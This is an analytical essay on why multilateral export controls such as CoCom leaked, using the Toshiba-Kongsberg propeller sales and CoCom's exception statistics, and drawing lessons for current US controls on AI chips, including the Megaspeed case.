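# Why multilateral technology controls leak, and what this implies for AI compute

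## What are multilateral technology controls, and what counts as a leak?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Each government makes and enforces its own. The controls become multilateral when several governments agree to withhold the same things from the same buyers, because a refusal by one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another. Most disputes are over dual-use items rather than weapons. Dual-use items are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools.

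The longest-running arrangement of this sort was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact partners and China from 1950 to 1994. Controlled goods still reached those countries, some smuggled and others exported under licence. The United States now leads a similar effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, but some of those chips are reaching it too.

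### From order to delivery

A US manufacturer with an order from a foreign buyer must first find out whether it needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, publishes the steps. The manufacturer compares its product with the control list, which sets out the technical specifications of items that need a licence. A product that matches an entry gets a code. A product that matches nothing goes into a residual class and, according to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, seldom needs a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or intended use raises concerns.

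The manufacturer then looks up the code and the destination in a chart, where an X marks a licence requirement. It checks the customer's name against the government's screening list and asks what the customer does and how it plans to use the product. BIS notes that most American commercial exports need no licence. Some of the others qualify for a licence exception, which permits any transaction that meets published conditions.

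If no exception fits, the manufacturer applies for a license. According to the National Law Review, the application gives the product's code, specifications, quantity and value, and the names, addresses and ownership of the end user and of the consignee, the party that takes delivery. It also includes an end-use statement explaining what the buyer will do with the goods. Much depends on this statement, but it is only a promise. For *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, interviewed officials and businessmen about CoCom's version of the statement. They said it was difficult to act against a communist buyer who broke the promise, and even harder to notice equipment moving from a civilian plant to a military one. One American official said "it makes us feel good" to receive the signed letters, but conceded that they might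 do little.

Government officials can look into the buyer before granting a licence and inspect the goods after shipment, and customs officers can stop a consignment whose papers do not match its contents. CoCom countries also used an import certificate, in which the buyer's government confirmed that it knew of the purchase, and a delivery verification, which confirmed that the goods had arrived. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of the American control system, lists these documents and inspections among the five things CoCom's members wanted when they asked outside countries to cooperate in the 1980s.

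Some controls still apply after delivery, if the buyer wants to re-export the item, that is, send it on to a third country. Under American law, a French firm that had bought a licensed American product needed another licence from Washington to resell it abroad, just as an American firm would. This is an extraterritorial control, meaning a state's claim to license or forbid transactions by foreign firms outside its territory. The National Academies found that no other CoCom member required re-export licences for goods leaving a member or cooperating country. The others relied on the importing country's own controls. Two similar machines could therefore leave France under different rules if only one had come from the United States.

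### CoCom

CoCom grew out of talks between the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. By 1948 the US government was recruiting other West European governments to a coordinated embargo, and the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb made the effort more urgent. The founders agreed on the framework in November 1949, so secretly that the Office of Technology Assessment doubted they ever wrote it down. It was most likely a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever licensing rules the members adopted unanimously.

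The committee began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17, according to a US House select committee.

American money helped bring the allies into CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe, imports and exports together, was about $1.8 billion. An American law, the Battle Act, later threatened to end aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist bloc. The United States never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies still stayed in CoCom. They had a military reason to stay,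 because NATO relied on better technology rather than trying to match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons.

CoCom kept three lists. One covered munitions and another covered atomic energy, and neither caused much debate. The industrial list held the dual-use items, in ten groups that ran from metalworking machinery to rubber products, and it had three grades:

- List I held embargoed items, which members agreed not to sell to the communist countries unless the committee granted an exception.
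- List II held items that a member could export up to a fixed quantity or value. Anything above that needed an exception.
- List III held items that a member could sell freely, provided that it watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

By one estimate, the embargo list had 86 entries in November 1949, 285 at the height of the Korean War in January 1952, and 149 in 1976. Members proposed additions and deletions at periodic reviews. In 1978 they agreed on criteria for what counted as "strategic": equipment designed for and used in military systems, unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, and goods in which the communist countries had a deficiency they could not overcome within a reasonable time in a war. Members argued over the last two criteria, which were open to interpretation. They also treated China differently from the Soviet Union,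 applying stricter rules from the Korean War until 1957 and looser ones from 1985.

Decisions had to be unanimous. A firm that wanted to sell an item on List I petitioned for an exception, and national representatives met in Paris every week to consider the requests. A single objection was enough to refuse a sale, but a member could let one through without approving of it, simply by not objecting.

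CoCom could veto exports, but it had no power to punish anyone who broke its rules. It was not based on a treaty, and its members had no legal duty to obey its decisions. The Associated Press' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* noted in 1988 that CoCom had a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris and no regulatory apparatus of its own. A firm that broke the rules could be punished only under national law. When a government broke them, American officials raised the matter privately and at a high diplomatic level, if they raised it at all. The veto also applied only to cases that a government chose to submit. Britain, for example, did not begin with the committee when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

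CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Its 42 member states, including Russia, agree on common control lists. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the group has no equivalent of CoCom's veto and that each government makes its own licensing decisions.

AI chips have renewed interest in this history. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, but it needs its allies' help because their firms make many of the chips and the machines that produce them. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) called for a new regime of allied democracies, partly because Russia can block decisions in the existing ones. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* treats CoCom as the longest single case study of such controls and concludes that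 it broadly worked. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is much less positive, describing how the control lists kept growing, the Soviet Union found ways round them, and the allies quarrelled. People who expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon see higher stakes, since a lead of months might then prove decisive. Using modelled scenarios, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the United States could double its compute advantage in 2027, from 6 to 12 times what Chinese firms can use, if it stopped smuggling, policed the renting of chips abroad and withdrew licences it has granted for one advanced chip, the H200.

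### Four kinds of leak

A leak, broadly defined, is any legal or illegal route by which a barred user obtains what a control was meant to deny. Counting only smuggling would miss a large part of the problem. Theft by spies also counts, though a licensing office can do little about it. Leaks through trade fall into four kinds.

Diversion is the illegal kind of leak, in which goods go to a user or a use other than the one declared. A front company may pose as the customer, or a buyer who made an honest declaration may resell the goods after delivery. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Soviet intelligence officers set up dummy companies, bribed customs and trade officials, and placed agents inside Western firms.

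A licensed sale may also prove harmful later. In the 1970s the Nixon administration allowed an American firm, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. Officials also allowed Western equipment to go into the Soviet truck plant at Kama River because they considered the equipment non-strategic, and trucks from the plant carried Soviet units into Afghanistan in 1979. Nobody had to deceive a licensing officer in either case. This kind of leak is the easiest to argue about because the harm is judged in hindsight. The bearing machines were a fairly clear loss, but it is harder to say what the Soviet army could not have done without the trucks.

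Buyers can also get a controlled item without deception from a state that does not control it. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality and cooperated with it only informally and not very predictably, yet they were major alternative sources of some products on its lists. By the 1980s newly industrialising countries could make controlled goods too, and CoCom's members had either to bring them into the system or to stop controlling what they made. The members offered outsiders no common economic reward for joining and no real penalty for refusing. Allies can cause the same problem. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study of AI and chip controls, found that American allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List, on which the US government names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But most of them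 have the power to impose some controls on advanced chips, so missing laws cannot fully explain cases where they impose none.

Use without possession was hardly an issue during the Cold War. Through remote access, a customer in a barred country can now rent chips in a data centre elsewhere and use them over a network. The chips never enter the barred country, so a rule against shipping them there doesn't apply. The US government addressed this in November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

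### Three gaps

The four kinds of leak are routes that stay open largely because of three gaps in the controls.

Firm incentives are a gap when sellers and middlemen gain more from a forbidden sale than they expect to lose. The expected loss is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a sale would earn $10 million, the fine is $50 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected loss is $5 million, and a firm that cares only about money will sell. Incentives sometimes discourage such sales. French and West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched their foreign rivals for illicit sales and were wary of equipping a future competitor. The Office was not persuaded that this self-interest always protected the companies' own industries, let alone security.

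National discretion is each member state's freedom to decide whether to license an export and how hard to enforce the rules. CoCom's veto limited discretion over licensing, at least on paper, but not over enforcement. A government could pass a strong law and assign only a few people to enforce it.

A licensing carve-out is an exception, waiver, exemption or threshold that lets some transactions through lawfully. CoCom's exceptions procedure and the permitted quantities on List II were both carve-outs. Governments usually have decent reasons for them, such as sparing harmless trade or saving officials' time. The 2026 rule on remote access, for instance, exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. But when governments publish the limits of a carve-out, buyers and sellers can also see exactly what they can do without asking permission.

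One set of purchases can involve all three gaps. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. About three weeks later a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified partner of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Megaspeed had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips.

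The carve-out was the headquarters test. Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper, so its suppliers shipped without a licence. They also stood to gain a lot of revenue and had little reason to check beyond the paperwork. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. National discretion then affected enforcement. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed listing Megaspeed for months.

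Investigators have yet to establish how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China, and the kind of leak depends on what they find. If the chips were secretly sent on to China, that would be diversion. If Chinese customers only rented them in Southeast Asian data centres, that was use without possession, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, three years after the company became an Nvidia partner. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

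## Why did Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sell forbidden machines to the Soviet Union?

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese machine-tool maker, sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled four of them. CoCom's rules forbade these sales, and both firms lied to their governments to get around them. Both were short of orders, and in 1981 neither had much reason to expect a punishment larger than the gain.

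A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter, and its axes are the separate movements it can make at the same time. Two axes are enough to cut a curve in a flat plate. A propeller blade twists along its length, so cutting one accurately takes more than two. In 1982–83 CoCom's members could sell the Soviet bloc a controller only if it coordinated at most two axes and did not run on a programmable computer. A government could license a three-axis controller as an exception.

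### Eight machines for Leningrad

The deal began in autumn 1979, as Wicken recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Tekmashimport, a Soviet state trading organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, which agreed to supply four MBP-110s. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. It worked on nine axes at once, using two five-axis controllers that shared one axis.

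The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg, which had recently won a large order from a Soviet factory at Volgodonsk. They also told both firms they wanted equipment of a quality that CoCom barred. Wako Koeki then took a less visible role, because Japanese officials were already watching its trade with Vietnam. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual exporter, took over.

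Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts from 1981. In the first, Tekmashimport bought the machines through C. Itoh, with five years of service and spare parts. In the second, it bought the controllers from Kongsberg. In the third, Kongsberg agreed to send the controllers to Toshiba Machine for installation. In the other two, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

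Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which licensed exports, that it was shipping a two-axis model called the TDP 70/110 to an electricity utility in Leningrad. According to the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company also disguised the machine itself by attaching a two-axis controller for export, and planned to convert the machine once it was in the Soviet Union. MITI certified that the shipment needed no approval. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were the permitted two-axis version.

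Neither country's customs service was equipped to check such claims against the goods. The court noted that MITI officials normally assumed applications were truthful and trusted a big trading house. The machines reached the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and early 1984, and staff from both firms went there to install them and train the operators. Soviet engineers also visited Japan four times to inspect the machines.

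In April 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four more propeller machines, this time with five axes. It declared them as drilling machines, and they were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

Toshiba Machine's two contracts were worth about $28 million in total, though accounts differ on the details. Wicken gives $17 million for the first four machines, and King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $17.4 million. The Tokyo court's figure of ¥4,125 million also comes to $17.4 million at 237 yen to the dollar, which is about the exchange rate of the time. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* prices the five-axis machines in the second contract at $10.7 million in its table of the sales. Its closing paragraph credits a similar sum to Kongsberg, but that looks like a slip, since Wicken puts Kongsberg's contract at only about $2 million.

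### Two firms short of orders

Toshiba Machine had turned to communist customers in 1975, when the oil shock cut demand for machine tools elsewhere. It called this programme the SR Project, after the Soviet Union and Romania. According to the Tokyo court, these customers were attractive because state planning kept demand steady, they paid reliably, and they asked for little service after the sale. Executives went ahead with the propeller machines despite objections within the company. Of the two managers the court convicted, one had disliked the plan but followed his boss's instructions, and the other was worried about falling Soviet orders.

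Kongsberg's computer division was in a worse position. It had hardly ever made a profit, and by 1981–83 it was under threat of closure. Larger competitors dominated the market for simple controllers, so the division had specialised in controllers for complicated machines. CoCom forbade it to sell these complex controllers in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, where it made about 30% of its controller sales. Its sales manager for the region later said that Kongsberg would have lost the Toshiba order if it had obeyed the rules.

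Many of the people involved also felt no moral duty to obey CoCom's rules. Wicken describes a common view among Norwegian engineers that the embargo was petty, out of date and useful mainly to American exporters. Norwegian law did not make it a crime to break the rules, although giving the ministry false information was a crime.

### How the sale came to light

In one account, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, a man named Kumagai, lost his job and threatened to expose the deal unless somebody paid him. Nobody did, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials instead told Wrubel's sources that they had worked out the deal from a series of clues. Some versions add that the US Navy had noticed Soviet submarines getting quieter, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* starts the story with American analysts discovering advanced propellers in 1987.

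The evidence better supports the account that Kumagai's letter exposed the sale. The Tokyo court accepted that he had informed CoCom, and Wicken points out that the US defence secretary wrote to Japan's prime minister that Japan had known about the case since 1985. American intelligence may well have confirmed what Kumagai reported. Either way, licensing and customs officers did not discover the sale.

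Once Kumagai had talked, the Japanese participants agreed to destroy their documents and give MITI a false report. American officials found Japan's response evasive and pressed for a proper investigation, which began in April 1987. The Americans did not tell Norway about Kongsberg's part until January 1987. Norwegian officials were sceptical at first, partly because earlier American accusations had proved unfounded.

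### What the sellers paid

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, or 12% of the company's exports. Japan also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Toshiba Machine's president resigned in May 1987, and the chairman and the president of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned in July.

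The criminal penalties were small. In March 1988 the Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, about one two-thousandth of the price of the nine-axis machines, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The time limit for prosecuting the export of those machines had passed, so the convictions covered only cutter heads and software, worth about ¥24 million, that the company had supplied for them in 1984.

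Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office, and ended the group's trade with the Warsaw Pact. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), anyone who had worked on sales to the Eastern bloc lost the right to work at Kongsberg in future. Police charged the sales manager who had signed the licence applications, but in June they announced that a two-year time limit prevented most other charges. By October, after a second round of investigation, they had charged three people.

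The US Congress wanted to go much further, and ten members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate rejected a permanent ban on sales by the two groups, but approved an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would bar imports from both for two to five years. Toshiba Corporation was then selling about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States. American companies that depended on its components lobbied against the ban.

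The Reagan administration also opposed the Garn amendment. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the administration blamed weak national control systems and said allied governments were responsible for fixing them. Its officials argued elsewhere that mandatory sanctions would discourage the allies from cooperating and invite retaliation. Japan and Norway were already tightening their export laws. Congress nevertheless put a version of the amendment into its 1988 trade act.

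### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Congress was angry mainly because the machines had supposedly made Soviet submarines quieter. Navies find submerged submarines largely by listening for them, and a badly shaped propeller is noisy. American politicians claimed that the sale had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its earlier level. The Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. One Pentagon official whom Wrubel cites put the cost at $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years, and King's College London reports claims of up to $100 billion.

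These figures are mostly estimates of what the United States would have to spend on new detection equipment to regain its lead. They are based on the assumption that the machines reduced that lead, and Wicken gives several reasons to doubt that they did so alone. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that the submarines' noise had halved every three years, and at that rate it would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without any sudden breakthrough. The US admiral responsible for submarine warfare called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

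Propellers are only one source of submarine noise, and many specialists thought that the machinery inside nuclear submarines mattered more. Several new classes of submarine with quieter hulls and engines entered service in the first half of the 1980s, while the first two Toshiba machines were in place only by December 1983. The US Navy secretary attributed much of the quieting to John Walker, an American naval officer who had spied for Moscow for 17 years.

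There is even doubt about which machines cut the submarine propellers. Wicken thinks that the nine-axis machines probably made propellers for aircraft carriers, and that five-axis machines from a French firm made the ones for submarines. Wrubel reports that American officials came to the same view of the nine-axis machines but suspected Toshiba Machine's own five-axis machines of making the submarine propellers.

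Specialists in Norway, and apparently in the United States, believed that Soviet craftsmen could already finish quiet propellers by hand, but slowly. On this view, the imported machines sped up production, so the Soviet navy, which had about 300 submarines, could replace its noisy propellers much sooner. That is a real military benefit, and probably the most plausible one, but it doesn't support the twentyfold claim or the larger dollar figures. The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security.

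Some of those who publicised the large estimates also had other aims. The Pentagon's export control office was opposing a campaign in Congress to relax the rules, and many in Congress were angry about the trade deficit with Japan. These motives don't make the estimates wrong, but outsiders could not check them because data on submarine noise were secret.

### The Norwegian police report

Norwegian police went through Kongsberg's records of sales to the East and reported in October 1987 that the Toshiba deal was one of many. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the report, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The report named seven companies as suspects, including Toshiba Machine and the French firm Ratier Forest. Apart from West Germany, the countries concerned ignored Norway's requests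 for help. The police also found that officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

The total makes the problem look both bigger and simpler than it was. Wicken, who used the police report itself, writes that the police examined 141 controllers from 1974 to 1987 and judged 112 of them to be in breach of CoCom's rules. His breakdown covers all but one of the 141:

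| Controllers | Number | Position under CoCom's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early computer-based units, sold by 1976 | 32 | Rules unclear at the time; police did not blame Kongsberg |
| Two-axis units | 29 | Allowed |
| Three-axis units | 55 | Kongsberg needed a licence for each and did not apply |
| Four-axis units | 7 | Forbidden, but apparently fitted to three-axis machines |
| Advanced units sold after 1976 | 17 | Clearly forbidden |

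Western governments commonly licensed three-axis controllers, so they would probably have approved most of these 55 sales if Kongsberg had asked. Some employees told police they thought they had general permission. The 17 advanced units are harder to excuse. Three went to Volgodonsk under a contract Kongsberg had signed before CoCom settled the rules in 1976, and it probably delivered them because it feared losing the whole order. Four went to Toshiba Machine. The other ten went into five-axis machines from Ratier Forest, later called Forest Line.

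The French firm had been selling such machines for years. Between 1974 and 1976 it supplied five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers to the Soviet Union, including to the Baltic Shipyard, which later bought from Toshiba Machine. The buyers used most of the machines to mill propellers, turbine blades and propeller models. When the sales came up in a CoCom working group in 1976, Britain and the United States thought the embargo covered the machines. France disagreed and had not submitted the case to the committee.

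Knowing of these sales would have made a refusal look pointless to Toshiba Machine, since the shipyard could go back to its French supplier. It would also have made punishment seem less likely, since France had faced no consequences. The evidence that its managers reasoned this way is indirect. They told the Tokyo court that European countries applied the rules far more leniently, but the judgment does not record whether they had the French machines in mind. The judges replied that a company of that size should have asked its government to seek looser rules instead of breaking the existing ones.

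### When does a forbidden sale pay?

The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the break-even probability is the profit divided by the penalty. A firm that cares only about money sells if it thinks its chance of getting caught is lower than this.

Toshiba Machine's two contracts were worth about $28 million. Its profit margin is not public, but at an assumed 20% it would have earned $5.6 million. With a penalty of $100 million, the break-even probability is 5.6%, so the company should have refused if it saw even a one-in-ten chance of detection. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, however:

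| Assumption | Profit from the sale | Penalty | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% margin, $100 million penalty | $5.6 million | $100 million | 5.6% |
| 10% margin | $2.8 million | $100 million | 2.8% |
| 40% margin | $11.2 million | $100 million | 11.2% |
| Penalty counted as lost profit, at a 20% margin | $5.6 million | $20 million | 28% |
| Court fine only | $5.6 million | about $16,000 | Sale pays even if detection is certain |
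| Two-year US import ban on the whole Toshiba group, at a 20% margin | $5.6 million | $920 million | 0.6% |

The fourth row is probably the fairest measure of Japan's trade ban. The ban blocked $100 million of Toshiba Machine's exports, but the company also saved the cost of making those goods. By this measure, the sale was worth the risk unless the managers thought the chance of detection was above about one in four.

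Sellers also benefit when penalties come late. Six years passed between the first contracts and the trade ban. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss of $100 million six years away is equivalent to a loss of $56 million today, which raises the break-even probability in the first row to about 10%. A short time limit on prosecutions can also remove part of the penalty. Japanese law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of the illegal exports, or about $52 million for the nine-axis machines, but prosecutors acted too late to charge anyone with exporting them.

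The penalty that mattered was the one the managers expected in 1981. Most earlier violations had caused little political trouble, and the managers could hardly have foreseen the reaction in Congress.

The gains and losses also fell on different people, which the calculation ignores. Toshiba Corporation owned only 50.8% of Toshiba Machine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, and said it had known nothing of the sale. It stood to lose billions of dollars in American sales, while its share of the assumed $5.6 million profit was only about half. The managers who made the decision were responsible for Toshiba Machine's orders, not for the parent company's American sales. Neither of the convicted managers was seeking personal profit, and Norwegian police found no sign that Kongsberg's staff had made money for themselves.

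Kongsberg's computer division had even less to lose from a later penalty, because without new orders it would probably close anyway. It did close in 1985, two years before the scandal, and the rest of the group faced the consequences.

Middlemen have a similar advantage. Wako Koeki stood to earn a finder's fee from each manufacturer, had no factory or famous name to protect, and received only a warning. It was still the weak point of the scheme, because its representative in Moscow knew everything about the deal and had little to lose by talking.

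A company has more to gain from selling when it fears losing later orders to a rival. Suppose Toshiba Machine expected to lose these contracts and another $28 million in later orders if it refused, because the shipyard would switch to a French supplier. The profit at stake would double to $11.2 million, and with a $100 million penalty the break-even probability would double to 11.2%. The refusal would do little harm to the Soviet buyer, which would get a similar machine anyway.

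### Do rivals police each other?

Some French and West German officials thought that commercial rivalry discouraged illicit sales. If they were right, a competitor should have exposed the Leningrad sales, or the sellers should have held back to protect their own markets.

The man who exposed the Toshiba deal had helped to arrange it. The obvious rival, Ratier Forest, was in no position to complain, because it had sold similar machines to the same shipyard. It also bought its controllers from Kongsberg, which also supplied machine builders in Sweden, Italy and West Germany. Competitors who share a supplier may learn a lot about each other's sales, but if one of them complains, investigators could find its own sales too.

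Fear of creating a competitor did not restrain them either. A Soviet shipyard that makes better propellers takes no business from a Japanese maker of milling machines. Kongsberg did face that risk but ignored it. In 1986 it opened a sales company in Moscow whose main tasks included getting a factory for numerical controllers built in the Soviet Union.

The officials may still have been right about some cases, since a sale that a firm gives up for fear of a rival's complaint leaves no record. Companies did sometimes learn of each other's sales. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. According to Wrubel, the US government first refused a licence, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators discovered that a French supplier had already exported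 such presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom treated the presses as unavailable elsewhere and turned down the American request.

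## How did CoCom's exceptions become a channel for controlled goods?

CoCom refused Cyril Bath's request, but it seldom refused others. From 1974 to 1977 its members considered 5,322 requests to sell embargoed goods and turned down 101, or about 2%. Exceptions had become a routine way to sell the Soviet bloc goods that members had agreed to withhold, above all computers. American critics complained most about two other lawful sales, of ball-bearing machines and of equipment for a truck plant, but most of that trade did not depend on CoCom's exceptions.

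### How a request went through

Each exception permitted a single sale. The item stayed on the embargo list, so another firm that wanted to sell the same item needed its own exception. The firm's government submitted the request to CoCom, and every other member studied it and recommended full approval, partial approval or refusal. Delegates settled the cases at their weekly meeting in Paris.

In Washington, the State Department received requests from American exporters and other members. Officials from five departments reviewed them, with advice from the CIA. They considered the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. If they could not agree, the case went to more senior officials.

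CoCom's procedures called for a decision within 18 days. If there was none, CoCom took up the case again two weeks later, and the requesting country could then grant extensions of one week at a time. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, calls the United States the main offender against these limits. The General Accounting Office, which audits government work for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know about the deadlines. Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected Washington of stalling to help American firms, but American exporters were hurt too, since getting CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to their cases.

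A single objection was enough to block a sale, but objections had no legal force, so a government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead. One State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, governments avoided a refusal by not submitting the sale to CoCom.

### What the figures show

CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967, $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977. American consumer prices rose by about 80% over the decade, so their real value rose roughly elevenfold. But the number of approvals fell by half between 1975 and 1977, while the average approved sale grew from about $112,000 to $256,000.

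| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refused, as share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Without those objections, the committee would have approved almost every case.

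The refusal rate makes CoCom look more permissive than it was, because governments could withdraw requests that were going badly. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. The withdrawn requests averaged over $5 million each, so a few big projects probably account for most of the total, and some of them may have collapsed for commercial reasons. Still, CoCom approved only 43% by value of the requests that were decided or withdrawn that year, compared with 88% in 1977.

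Computers made up at least half the value of approved exceptions in every year from 1973 to 1977. American firms led the world in computers and were sometimes the only supplier, which helps explain why the United States had the strictest policy of any member but also used exceptions the most. OTA wrote that the United States made about half of all requests, but its figures show an American share of 39–44% of requests in 1974–77, and 43–49% of approvals in 1976 and 1977. CoCom refused none of these American requests. Several American departments had already screened them, and the United States, the member most likely to object to a request, would not object to its own.

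Some of OTA's figures contradict each other. One table gives 886 approvals for 1977 and another gives 836. The lower number is probably right, because adding the refusals, withdrawals and pending cases to it gives the stated total. The conflict over computer sales is more serious. The table of computer sales lists $120 million approved in 1974, but another table lists only $119 million for approved sales of all kinds. The computer table also says that computers were 66% of the total, which implies a total of about $182 million. Its percentages imply totals larger than the other table's in the other years too, so the two tables probably counted different sets of cases. Computers dominate on either count, but their exact share is uncertain.

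### The ball-bearing machines

The officials who approved the Bryant Grinder sale knew the risk. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) reconstructs the decision from government files. It does not name the company, but the date and the machines match the Bryant sale.

The Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961, because precision bearings go into weapons as well as civilian goods. When the question came up again in 1972, a committee of officials from several departments unanimously recommended refusal because they believed the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. Their advice reached the White House just before President Nixon visited Moscow, and he never adopted it. After his return, the government reopened the case on the ground that the Soviet Union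 could buy comparable machines elsewhere. Nixon's stated policy ruled out that argument for exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched American and Swiss machines working side by side and concluded they were comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without addressing whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling.

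The sale needed an American licence, which the United States could decide on at its own discretion. It probably needed no CoCom exception, because America's allies had declined earlier proposals to embargo such machines.

Critics later made strong claims about the damage. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, puts the number of machines at 164 and calls the bearings they made essential to the guidance of long-range missiles. But the Soviet Union had a shortage of precision bearings, which implies that it already had some, and it had apparently bought Swiss grinders and miniature bearings as well. The sale may therefore have provided more or better bearings without enabling missiles that Soviet engineers could not otherwise have built. Settling this would require knowing which bearings went into which missiles and how many the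 Swiss machines could have made.

### The Kama River trucks

The Kama River plant began production in 1976 and became the largest truck factory in the world. According to the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985), Soviet buyers signed nearly $1.3 billion in contracts for the plant with Western firms, including about $500 million with American ones.

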